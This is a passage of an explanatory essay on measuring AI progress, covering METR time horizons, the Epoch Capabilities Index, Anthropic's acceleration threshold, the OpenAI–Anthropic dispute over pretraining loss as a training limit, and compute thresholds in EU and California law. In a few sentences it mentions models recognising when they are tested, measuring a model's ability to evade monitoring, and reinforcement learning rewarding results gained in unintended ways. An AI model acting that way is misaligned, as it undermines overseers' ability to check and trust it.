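Another objection is that METR chose software, where AI companies put much of their effort and where a computer can check the answers. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, thinks the clear trend suggests that the measure tracks something real, but notes that AI fails at some spatial reasoning puzzles that people solve in seconds, and quickly does other things that would take a person extremely long. METR replied by applying the method to other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons were also growing in science and mathematics, but that those for operating a computer through its screen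 were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. A model therefore has no single time horizon, and METR's famous chart shows the one for software.

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, questioned this assumption. They estimated the relationship from the data instead, and found that two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for models as 30-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small improvement, while going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger one. This means that equal steps on the chart are not equal gains in ability, a problem thermometer makers also had when they divided their tubes evenly between two fixed points. Nguyen and Fithian still accept the exponential trend.

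### Tidy tasks and messy work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic score. Kwa and colleagues anticipated this criticism and rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a task is novel or its surroundings change while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. But they improved at similar rates on both, and METR found no sign of a plateau on the messy ones. This was a reasonable answer in 2025, but even the messiest tasks in the set had to be scored automatically.

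Data from inside the companies now suggest a much larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own employees' tasks with horizons that Naam extrapolated from METR's chart. For the best model in early September, the extrapolated 80% horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for real work, implying that OpenAI's estimate was about 12 minutes. When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the ratio was 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

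Some of this gap may come from whose time the companies measured. If OpenAI counted the time of employees who already knew the code, METR's contractor experiment implies that the same tasks would be 5 to 18 times longer on METR's scale. Naam's other figure is an extrapolation, and he acknowledges the objection that some of the employees' requests may have been impossible. Even so, a 33-fold gap is hard to explain away completely, and it is good evidence against the idea that a one-day horizon means a model can replace a day of someone's work.

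### One score from forty benchmarks

Epoch AI took a different approach, for which Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, supplied the statistics. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) borrows item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Every model gets one ability, C, and every benchmark one difficulty, D. The model's expected score is

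score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D))),

where α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known results at once, much as Arena does with votes.

Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through a third model that shares a benchmark with each. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 90%. On a hard benchmark, B scores 25% and model C scores 50%. If α is 1 for both benchmarks, the formula puts B 2.2 units above A and C 1.1 units above B, so C is 3.3 units above A.

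Epoch AI fixes the scale with two anchors, as the thermometer makers did with ice and steam. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150. If A and C in the example were those two models, B would score 143.

As with Arena scores, percentage differences between ECI values are meaningless. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it back into expected scores on particular benchmarks. A time horizon is much easier to picture because it is expressed as an amount of human working time. However, ECI has the advantage of not requiring human timings. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' results, so the index can include almost any test that several models have taken.

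The two measures use different tasks and different ways of judging difficulty, so agreement between them would be informative. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of four metrics, apparently when models trained to reason before answering arrived in 2024. But the evidence came mostly from programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train on the results. Epoch AI cautions that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

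### A safety threshold measured in index points

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, AECI, which includes internal benchmarks that outsiders cannot see. In November 2026 AECI became important to Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains the threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company meets it when capabilities improve at twice their fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.

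METR spent months inside the company investigating the same question. It estimated that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the increase but had no decisive evidence. Its range for the pace of capabilities overall was roughly 1.3 to 3 (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

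The ratio of 1.9 does not depend on the arbitrary anchors, because doubling the size of a point would double the speed in both periods. It does depend on a point near the top of the scale representing as much progress as a point near the bottom, and that equivalence comes from the shape of the curve and the choice of benchmarks. IQ points have the same weakness. Measuring progress by pretraining loss instead even changes the conclusion about whether it sped up in 2026.

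The figure also depends on how one draws the trend lines. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that the data fit about as well if one assumes a sudden jump when Anthropic built its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. It also raises the possibility that index scores tend to form straight lines whatever happens, because people design new benchmarks in response to what models can already do. A reader of the public graph cannot choose between these accounts with much confidence. METR had better evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative.

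Some writers now treat the index as if it had effects of its own. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a feedback loop of AI improving AI, in which "more ECI" produces more research labour, which eventually produces more ECI. This is harmless as shorthand among specialists, but a score does not itself produce research, and such an argument has to establish how much research a more capable model can do.

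### Running out of long tasks

In early 2026 METR was already struggling to keep up with the models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. In January METR had enlarged the set to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new values fell within the old margins of error, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), so changing the tasks had little effect on the scale. But for 29% of the enlarged set, METR had no valid human timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

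Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Estimates become this imprecise when a model completes nearly all the tasks, because there are almost no failures from which to locate the task length at which it would fail half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that errors in the task lengths may have inflated the best models' horizons. A correction might cut those horizons by about 30%, though the right figure could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

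More tasks would help, but adding them takes a lot of skilled work. METR typically had about four people attempt each task, so 50 new 100-hour tasks would need 20,000 hours, eight times as much as the entire original study, and many of the attempts would fail. The chart based on the 228 tasks ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026.

People kept quoting time horizons after METR stopped measuring them. They estimated a new model's horizon from its ECI, using the past relationship between the two measures. Naam's 26.7 hours is one such estimate. It has the same unit as the earlier figures, but nobody has timed a person on the tasks it refers to. Regnault stopped using his mercury thermometers at temperatures where they failed his test, and he had an air thermometer to replace them. Forecasters who convert ECI into hours have no second instrument that works in the range they care about.

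On 20 November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. It introduced a new index, MCI, alongside the time horizon. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the new tasks, some of which METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Others are open-ended, including one in which models had to design a new test of AI for METR's researchers. The researchers judged none of the designs useful, but they rated the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

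These tasks address the complaint about tidy work but lose the features that made the original measure persuasive. Their lengths are estimated rather than timed, which is weaker evidence, and METR's staff judge whether a design is useful, which brings back the expert judgement that automatic scoring was supposed to replace. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* proposes recording several properties of each task instead of human time alone, including the combined cost of the people and AI needed to complete it. That cost should be easier to observe for a project lasting months, since companies already record their spending on wages and computing. But it would fall as AI gets cheaper, so the same task's measured difficulty would change every year.

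## Pretraining loss as a measure of general intelligence and a proposed limit on training

METR ran short of tasks that were hard enough for the newest models. Pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting each piece of text, avoids this problem because any fresh text can serve as a test, and a computer can score it without timing people or consulting experts. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies adopt loss as a common measure of progress and agree on limits based partly on it. Twelve days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who had led the work that made loss important, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

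### Predicting loss before training

In January 2020 Kaplan was a physicist at Johns Hopkins University who also worked with OpenAI. He and colleagues there trained language models of many sizes on web text and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as they used more computing power. When they divided that power well between a larger model and more training, the curve was

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times as many operations multiply the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, an improvement of 11%. Some of the trends in the study held over a ten-million-fold range.

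This formula can't hold forever, because it lets loss fall to zero, and even a perfect model would be surprised by some of what people write. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind added a floor. They trained more than 400 models and fitted

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28.

Here N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable weights, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The estimates are 1.69 for E, the floor, and about 406 for A and 411 for B. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a company with a fixed budget has to trade model size against the amount of text.

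Hoffmann's group used the formula to criticise DeepMind's own largest model, Gopher. They trained a smaller model, Chinchilla, on much more text with about the same computing power.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

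Chinchilla also scored about seven percentage points higher than Gopher on a large collection of exam questions. A 0.05 reduction in loss was therefore useful, and researchers could use the formula to achieve it without more compute.

Companies began to plan training runs this way. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Engineers could now use a few cheap runs to learn whether an expensive one was worth starting.

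Predicting what the finished model will be able to do is harder. A common method first uses computing power to predict loss (or a similar quantity), then uses that to predict a benchmark score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the errors of the two steps compound. In 130 experiments at Apple, they predicted accuracy directly from computing power, which worked better than the two-step method. For models trained with up to 6.7 times the computing power of those they had fitted, the predictions were off by about two percentage points on average. But all of these models were trained in a similar way, and the study doesn't cover the effects of changing how a company trains a model after pretraining.

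### A forecast built on the floor

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI used scaling laws to forecast how much computing power very capable AI would need. They called their method the Direct Approach because it does not compare machines to brains. It relies on the gap between a model's loss and the lowest loss any model could reach. An ideal judge reading human writing gains, on average, exactly that much evidence per token that the model did not write it. If the gap were zero, no judge could tell the model's writing from human writing.

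Chinchilla's loss was 0.25 per token above the floor, by Hoffmann's figures. An ideal judge who starts undecided and wants odds of 9 to 1 needs ln 9, or about 2.2, units of evidence, which takes about nine tokens. Barnett and Besiroglu reasoned that a model able to keep a judge uncertain for the length of a scientific paper could probably do the work of writing one. They allowed for people needing more text than an ideal judge would.

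That allowance is a guess about readers, and it lowers the estimate of the computing needed by a factor of a hundred billion. In Hoffmann's formula, ten times the computing power reduces the distance from the floor by only about 30%. To deceive an ideal judge over 3,000 tokens, the distance would have to shrink to 0.0007, which takes around 10^40 operations. If human readers need 50 times as much text as an ideal judge, around 10^29 operations would be enough.

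The floor is also uncertain. Besiroglu and others at Epoch AI refitted Hoffmann's data in 2024 and got 1.82 instead of 1.69, which reduces Chinchilla's distance from the floor to about 0.16. Barnett and Besiroglu offered their result as an upper bound because someone might find a way to train a capable model that takes less compute than imitating human text ever more closely. Such methods have since appeared, and they are the main reason for the current dispute about loss.

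### Compression and intelligence

A good predictor of text is also a good compressor, as Shannon's imaginary twins showed. The further claim that a good compressor is intelligent has a long history. In 2006 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter endowed a prize for compressing a large extract from Wikipedia because he believed better compression would require something like understanding. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, liked to illustrate the idea with a detective novel. To predict the name after "the murderer is" near the end of the book, a reader has to have followed the plot.

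Pachocki holds a strong version of this view. He describes the methods of modern AI as mostly ways of "*harnessing*" intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. If he is right, loss measures the source of a model's abilities, while benchmarks measure some of the uses developers have made of that source.

The best-known test of the claim is *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), by Yuzhen Huang and colleagues. They measured how many bits per character about 30 public models needed to compress recent text, code and mathematical papers, and compared these figures with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks. In each area the relationship was nearly linear, with a correlation of around −0.95. The models came from different organisations and varied in size and design, so one company's method cannot alone explain the result. Krajewski and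 colleagues also cite work by Du and others in which some abilities appeared once loss fell below a particular value.

However, Huang's group tested base models, which have been through pretraining only. Perplexity tracked recognition errors in the 1990s under a similar condition, when the models compared were n-gram models trained on the same kind of text. Most models that people use in 2026 have had a great deal of further training.

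Averaging over tokens also hides some important differences. Suppose a mathematical proof is 1,000 tokens long and depends on a single step. One model gives the right token at that step a probability of 1%, and another gives it 90%. If they predict everything else equally well, their average losses differ by just ln 90 / 1,000, or about 0.0045, but only the second model is likely to produce the proof.

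Loss can even favour the model that is right less often. In the example below each model predicts ten words.

| Model | Probability given to the correct words | Words it gets right | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 for nine words, 0.001 for one | 9 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.55 for eight words, 0.3 for two | 8 | 0.72 |

Model A scores much worse because it was almost certain of one wrong answer. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity favours a more confident model only if its accuracy rises by a matching amount. The paper also proves that if a certain kind of model predicts some text accurately and confidently, there must be other text that it predicts wrongly but with very low perplexity.

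The choice of text also matters. Smith, Richardson and Dodge (2023) built a benchmark from 546 sources of English and computer code, including individual Reddit forums and programming languages, because they thought developers should not assume that a model's perplexity on one kind of text applies to others. The fit is therefore strong for base models across broad collections of text, but it is weaker evidence about a specific ability or text, or about a model with extensive post-training.

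### OpenAI's curve and the proposed limits

OpenAI had kept its losses secret for years, since competitors could use them to judge how good its pretraining is. Pachocki published a chart of the losses for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI had measured all of them on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. The chart's unit is log-perplexity, another name for loss. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation and remarks on how well this simple statistic still follows people's impressions of what models can do.

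Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, reads the chart as showing a pretraining loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and around 0.76 for an unnamed model that OpenAI had not released. These losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1, or that many equally likely choices per token. The lowest values on the chart date from the months when OpenAI's models began to solve famous open problems in mathematics.

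Pachocki expected further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He did not know what they would be, and warned that perhaps nobody was testing for them yet. He also expected the safety of such models to be harder to check, partly because they would more often recognise when they were being tested. So he proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Companies would commit not to pass the first limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

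This is a form of pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development until safety work catches up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for pacing. A limit on loss is attractive in practice because scaling laws let a company estimate a model's final loss before training starts, and so predict whether a run is likely to cross the limit.

The figure of 0.68 to 0.70 has much less support than the curve. A log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, so the predicted change would come when the model's predictions of OpenAI's code are, on average, as uncertain as a coin toss. There is no known reason why that should matter. Pachocki extrapolated the range from recent models, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale.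 Researchers can forecast loss years ahead, but they learn what a model with a given loss can do only after training and using it.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) collects early reactions to the article, including Yudkowsky's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the most important thing the company had published in a while. Ajeya Cotra of METR described perplexity as a natural metric for tracking AI and setting limits. Another METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, doubted that perplexity was exactly the right metric but preferred a limit based on it to one based on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration came from using that power more efficiently.

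### More tokens, lower loss

Companies would have to agree on a unit before they could share a limit, because loss is usually averaged per token and each company splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict the same page of code equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one company splits the page into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token would be 0.90 and about 0.69.

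| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Total surprise over the page | 90 | 90 |
| Tokens | 100 | 130 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Characters | 400 | 400 |
| Loss per character | 0.225 | 0.225 |

Judged by the per-token figures, company A's model looks like one from 2024 and company B's appears to have reached the window in which Pachocki expects transformative abilities, even though the two models are equally good. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out on the day of the proposal that this difference exists in practice. Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic closer to any fixed limit.

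Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. The last row of the table shows that they were right about the arithmetic. Davidmanheim's complaint was that people who want a common rule should not leave their competitors to explain why it needs correcting.

Every company would also have to measure loss on the same text. OpenAI's code is secret, and it would no longer be a fair test if OpenAI shared it and other companies trained their models on it. Anthropic measures loss on its own code, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that readers can therefore compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their levels. Thermometer makers in Halley's time likewise each used a private standard. A neutral body could keep fresh text secret and test every model on it, as the National Bureau of Standards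 did for speech recognition, but nobody has yet set this up for loss.

### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in return and called loss an excellent research tool. His first objection to using loss as a limit was that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. In that stage, a model tries tasks, such as fixing a program or solving a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This can make a model much more capable while barely changing how well the underlying base model predicts text.

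The figures that oaoage reproduces from his article set loss beside Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, yet their index scores differ by 22 points, more than the distance between the index's two anchors. GPT-4.5 has clearly the lowest loss but scores below either reasoning model. Anthropic's own models follow the same pattern with smaller differences. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

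A defender of Pachocki could answer that GPT-4o's base model already contained the ability that o3 later displayed, and that reinforcement learning only brought it out. Raschka describes the two stages in roughly this way, with pretraining supplying knowledge and later training giving the model access to it. That may well be true, but it does little to justify a limit based on pretraining loss. Within a year, OpenAI produced models scoring 127 and 149 with about the same loss, and nobody could have told from the loss how much further scores would rise.

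In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured how fast models across the industry improve when perplexity stays the same. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and calculated the perplexity of their base models in a way that did not depend on their tokenizers. He then used a linear regression to predict the capability index from perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models overall.

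If the same held at the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov said he did not know whether it would, especially once a cap had made post-training the only way forward. Companies would then move their researchers and computing power to post-training, and the 6.9 points could well increase. But he said that halving the pace would be better than doing nothing, and might even be the right amount.

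Kaplan's second objection was that developers can change the number without changing the model much, by organising training or formatting the test differently. Companies gamed ImageNet and Chatbot Arena to make their models look better, but under a cap they would want them to look worse, which is usually easier. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to every Z, but it could still be arbitrarily capable. One less obvious method would be to hold back certain material from pretraining and teach it afterwards.

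In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman also thought it would be easy to raise perplexity while hardly affecting the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be trivial but considered perplexity harder to game than most of the alternatives. Both positions are plausible, and which one matters depends on whether outsiders can inspect the training, because an inspector who saw only the final perplexity would have little chance of noticing sabotage.

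The last objection was that a limit on pretraining could be dangerous, because it would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought could be the riskier method. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, while reinforcement learning rewards it for results, so it may learn to get them in ways its makers did not intend. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, describes another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend the waiting period finding better training methods and then put all of those improvements into the next model at once when the limit lifted. Stein-Perlman made the same criticism and preferred to cap computing power, which would also restrict the experiments that lead to better methods.

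Kaplan proposed a combination of measures instead, covering a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had suggested three others: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. These measures are closer than loss to what people fear about pacing, but they are harder for outsiders to verify, partly because Anthropic's index includes internal benchmarks. OpenAI and Anthropic each recommended a measure it already had and had calculated by its own rules.

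### Why loss began to fall faster

Two days after OpenAI's article, METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. From 0.76, loss would reach Pachocki's window in around three years at the slower rate, or in five or six months at the faster rate, which would be spring 2027.

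The factor of seven is less certain than the speed-up itself. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), other reasonable ways of fitting the trend give factors from four to ten. Equal drops in loss may also not correspond to equal changes in anything else. Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss on OpenAI's code. If it is 0.3, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 removed a third of the avoidable loss, but if it is 0.6, the fall removed almost 60%.

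One possible cause is that AI had begun to speed up AI research. Many readers had this in mind because METR was investigating it at Anthropic. gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* and thinks METR should have included it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem around March 2026 with a model called Spud. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Unused computing power allowed several larger runs to follow quickly.

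The published figures fit this account fairly well. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to o3 in April 2025, OpenAI's loss fell by less than 0.01. From GPT-4 to the unreleased model, it fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, which is twice METR's slow rate and a quarter of the fast one. A steady flow of research that reached no product for two years and then arrived all at once would produce the same bend in the curve. In that case, the steep part should flatten when the backlog is used up, whereas a speed-up caused by AI might continue. Results from a few more models should help distinguish between the two explanations.

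Part of the bend could also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart does not correct for this. If the new tokens were on average 5% longer, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.86 on the old ones, and the curve would have been less flat before 2026. OpenAI also concedes that its sample of code is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspected that the shape was an artefact and objected that recent models train more heavily on code, which would make them look better than they are on a test made of code. Ivanov's results count against the objection about code, since he got much the same answer with code, web text and other material, though only for open models.

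Raschka would have liked to see the same chart plotted against computing power instead of dates, which would help show whether OpenAI's models improved because the training runs got bigger or because the methods got better. Anthropic's curve helps a little with that question. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, perhaps because the loss had never stalled. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased models at the end of that curve, the last of which, from November, had a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than any Claude model the public could use.

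### The indices did not bend at the same time

If loss measured general intelligence, OpenAI's scores on capability indices should also have started to climb faster in early 2026. METR found no such change in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in its own index, MCI. A late-2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, looked at each company separately and found that OpenAI's scores had started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025.

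OpenAI's index scores therefore began rising faster while its loss was almost flat, and its loss began falling faster without a visible change in its index scores. The two measures evidently respond to different kinds of progress.

METR suggested a reason in a research note of 5 December, which it said was less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Loss measures how well a base model predicts one token at a time, with no opportunity to think. The benchmarks behind an index let a model write any amount before it answers. A model can thus improve by predicting each token better or by making better use of many tokens, for example by trying an approach, finding an error and starting again. The contribution of each to OpenAI's models has varied over the years. If gains from longer reasoning slowed in 2026 just as gains from pretraining grew, the index would have kept rising in a nearly straight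 line.

The explanation accounts for GPT-4o and o3, which differ mainly in how they use extra tokens. For 2026, it depends on one kind of progress slowing at about the same time as the other sped up, and METR offered it only as a hypothesis. dprkay suggested that the indices' scores might tend to form straight lines whatever happens, in which case the indices may also have missed a real acceleration. nostalgebraist's observation is also relevant to METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of 1.9. OpenAI's earlier break came when AI agents were still too weak to contribute much to research. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused that break, it could also have caused Anthropic's later one.

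### The limits already in law

Governments already identify the most powerful models by the total number of operations used in training, which is the C in Kaplan's first formula. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its maker must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies must publish safety information when they release such a model, and the largest must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

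The European figure came out of negotiations between the European Parliament, the member states and the Commission in December 2023. The Commission explained at the time that the figure, a power of ten, covered the most advanced models then available, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

California's figure began as a temporary federal threshold. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report on their most powerful models and instructed the Commerce Department to decide which models should count. Until it did, the threshold would be 10^26 operations, which was probably more than any company had yet used. California's legislature put the same figure into SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed partly because it singled out models by size and cost. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the legislature kept the figure for SB 53.

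Computing power is a useful measure for lawmakers because a company knows it before training begins, it does not depend on the tokenizer or the choice of text, and records of chips and running time make it hard to hide. When regulators chose it, it was also a fair guide to capability, because the scaling laws connected the two. But that connection changes whenever somebody finds a better way to train. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024, based partly on scores on the old Penn Treebank text, that the computing power needed to reach a given perplexity had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that required 10^26 operations in October 2023 would require about 4 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the European limit.

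According to 凤凰网, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, Kaplan's co-author on the scaling laws, wrote around the time Kaplan's article appeared that people often overestimate the computing power behind the company's models. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in a training run, and many had used far fewer.

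Some of these models may still count as frontier models in California, since the law counts the operations in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as those in the original run. The law still covers Anthropic as a company if it has trained even one model above the threshold. But a model can evidently be among the best in the world and fall below a threshold meant to identify such models. Europe's lower threshold probably covers more of them, along with many weaker models.

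A limit on loss would not go out of date in this way, because a more efficient method that produces a better predictor also produces a lower loss. But it would not cover reinforcement learning, which California's law at least includes in its count of operations. Both laws allow for revision. The Commission can change the European threshold without a new act of parliament, and from January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions.

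## Who sets the benchmarks, and whether they measure intelligence

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue publicly about loss because both had published their loss curves. Most benchmarks attract no such argument. Researchers have created thousands of them, and a reader of one paper can't easily tell who else uses its benchmark or why the researchers chose it. Several groups have therefore studied many benchmarks at once. Two of these studies used data from Papers With Code, a website where volunteers, helped by software from Facebook's AI laboratory, recorded which datasets researchers had used and the scores they reported.

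### Twelve institutions

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, used the site's records to measure how evenly researchers spread their work over the available datasets. They grouped papers by task, such as face recognition or translation, and calculated each task's Gini coefficient, a statistic economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. A task with five datasets would have that value if one accounted for 60% of the uses, two for 15% each and two for 5% each. After adjusting for task size and age, Koch's group estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.11 since 2015.

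Researchers often borrowed popular datasets from other tasks. In the median computer vision task, about 72% of papers used datasets made for another task, compared with 27% in the median language task. Only 7.5% of papers on generating images used datasets designed for that purpose. Borrowing saves money and is not a mistake in itself, but photographs labelled for object recognition may be a poor guide to whether a generated picture is any good.

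The best-known result comes from Koch and colleagues, who traced 43,140 uses of datasets to the institution of each dataset's last-named author. Twelve institutions, most of them Western, accounted for more than half of those uses. Counting only the last author leaves out partners at other institutions, but that alone seems unlikely to explain so much concentration.

Some concentration is useful, as the researchers acknowledge, because people can't compare methods without a common test. Large datasets are also expensive, and a few depend on records that only certain hospitals or companies hold. The researchers suspected that this concentration lets the same institutions steer the field towards their own interests, but they did not test this. Their most troubling example was face recognition, where eight datasets dominated. Four of the eight had received funding only from companies, the US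 military or the Chinese government. The creators of two of the eight had withdrawn them, one after a privacy controversy.

### Benchmarks that nobody takes up

A year later, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) examined 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from the same website. Only 51% had results from three or more dates, so nearly half had hardly been used after their release. The true share of little-used benchmarks may be a little lower, because the website missed some papers. Among language datasets released in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined.

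Ott's group also studied how record scores changed over time. They needed at least five successive records spread over a year or more, which only 654 benchmarks had. Some of these benchmarks report several scores, so the group had 1,079 curves, which they sorted by shape using software.

| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little change | 378 | 35% |
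| Little change, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22% |

The second group includes the saturated benchmarks, on which systems can hardly improve any further. But a curve also goes flat when researchers run out of ideas or lose interest, and its shape does not distinguish these causes. Nobody knows the highest achievable score on most benchmarks, since wrong labels can put 100% out of reach. Ott and colleagues therefore measured each new record as a share of the improvement so far:

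r = (new record − previous record) / (latest record − first result).

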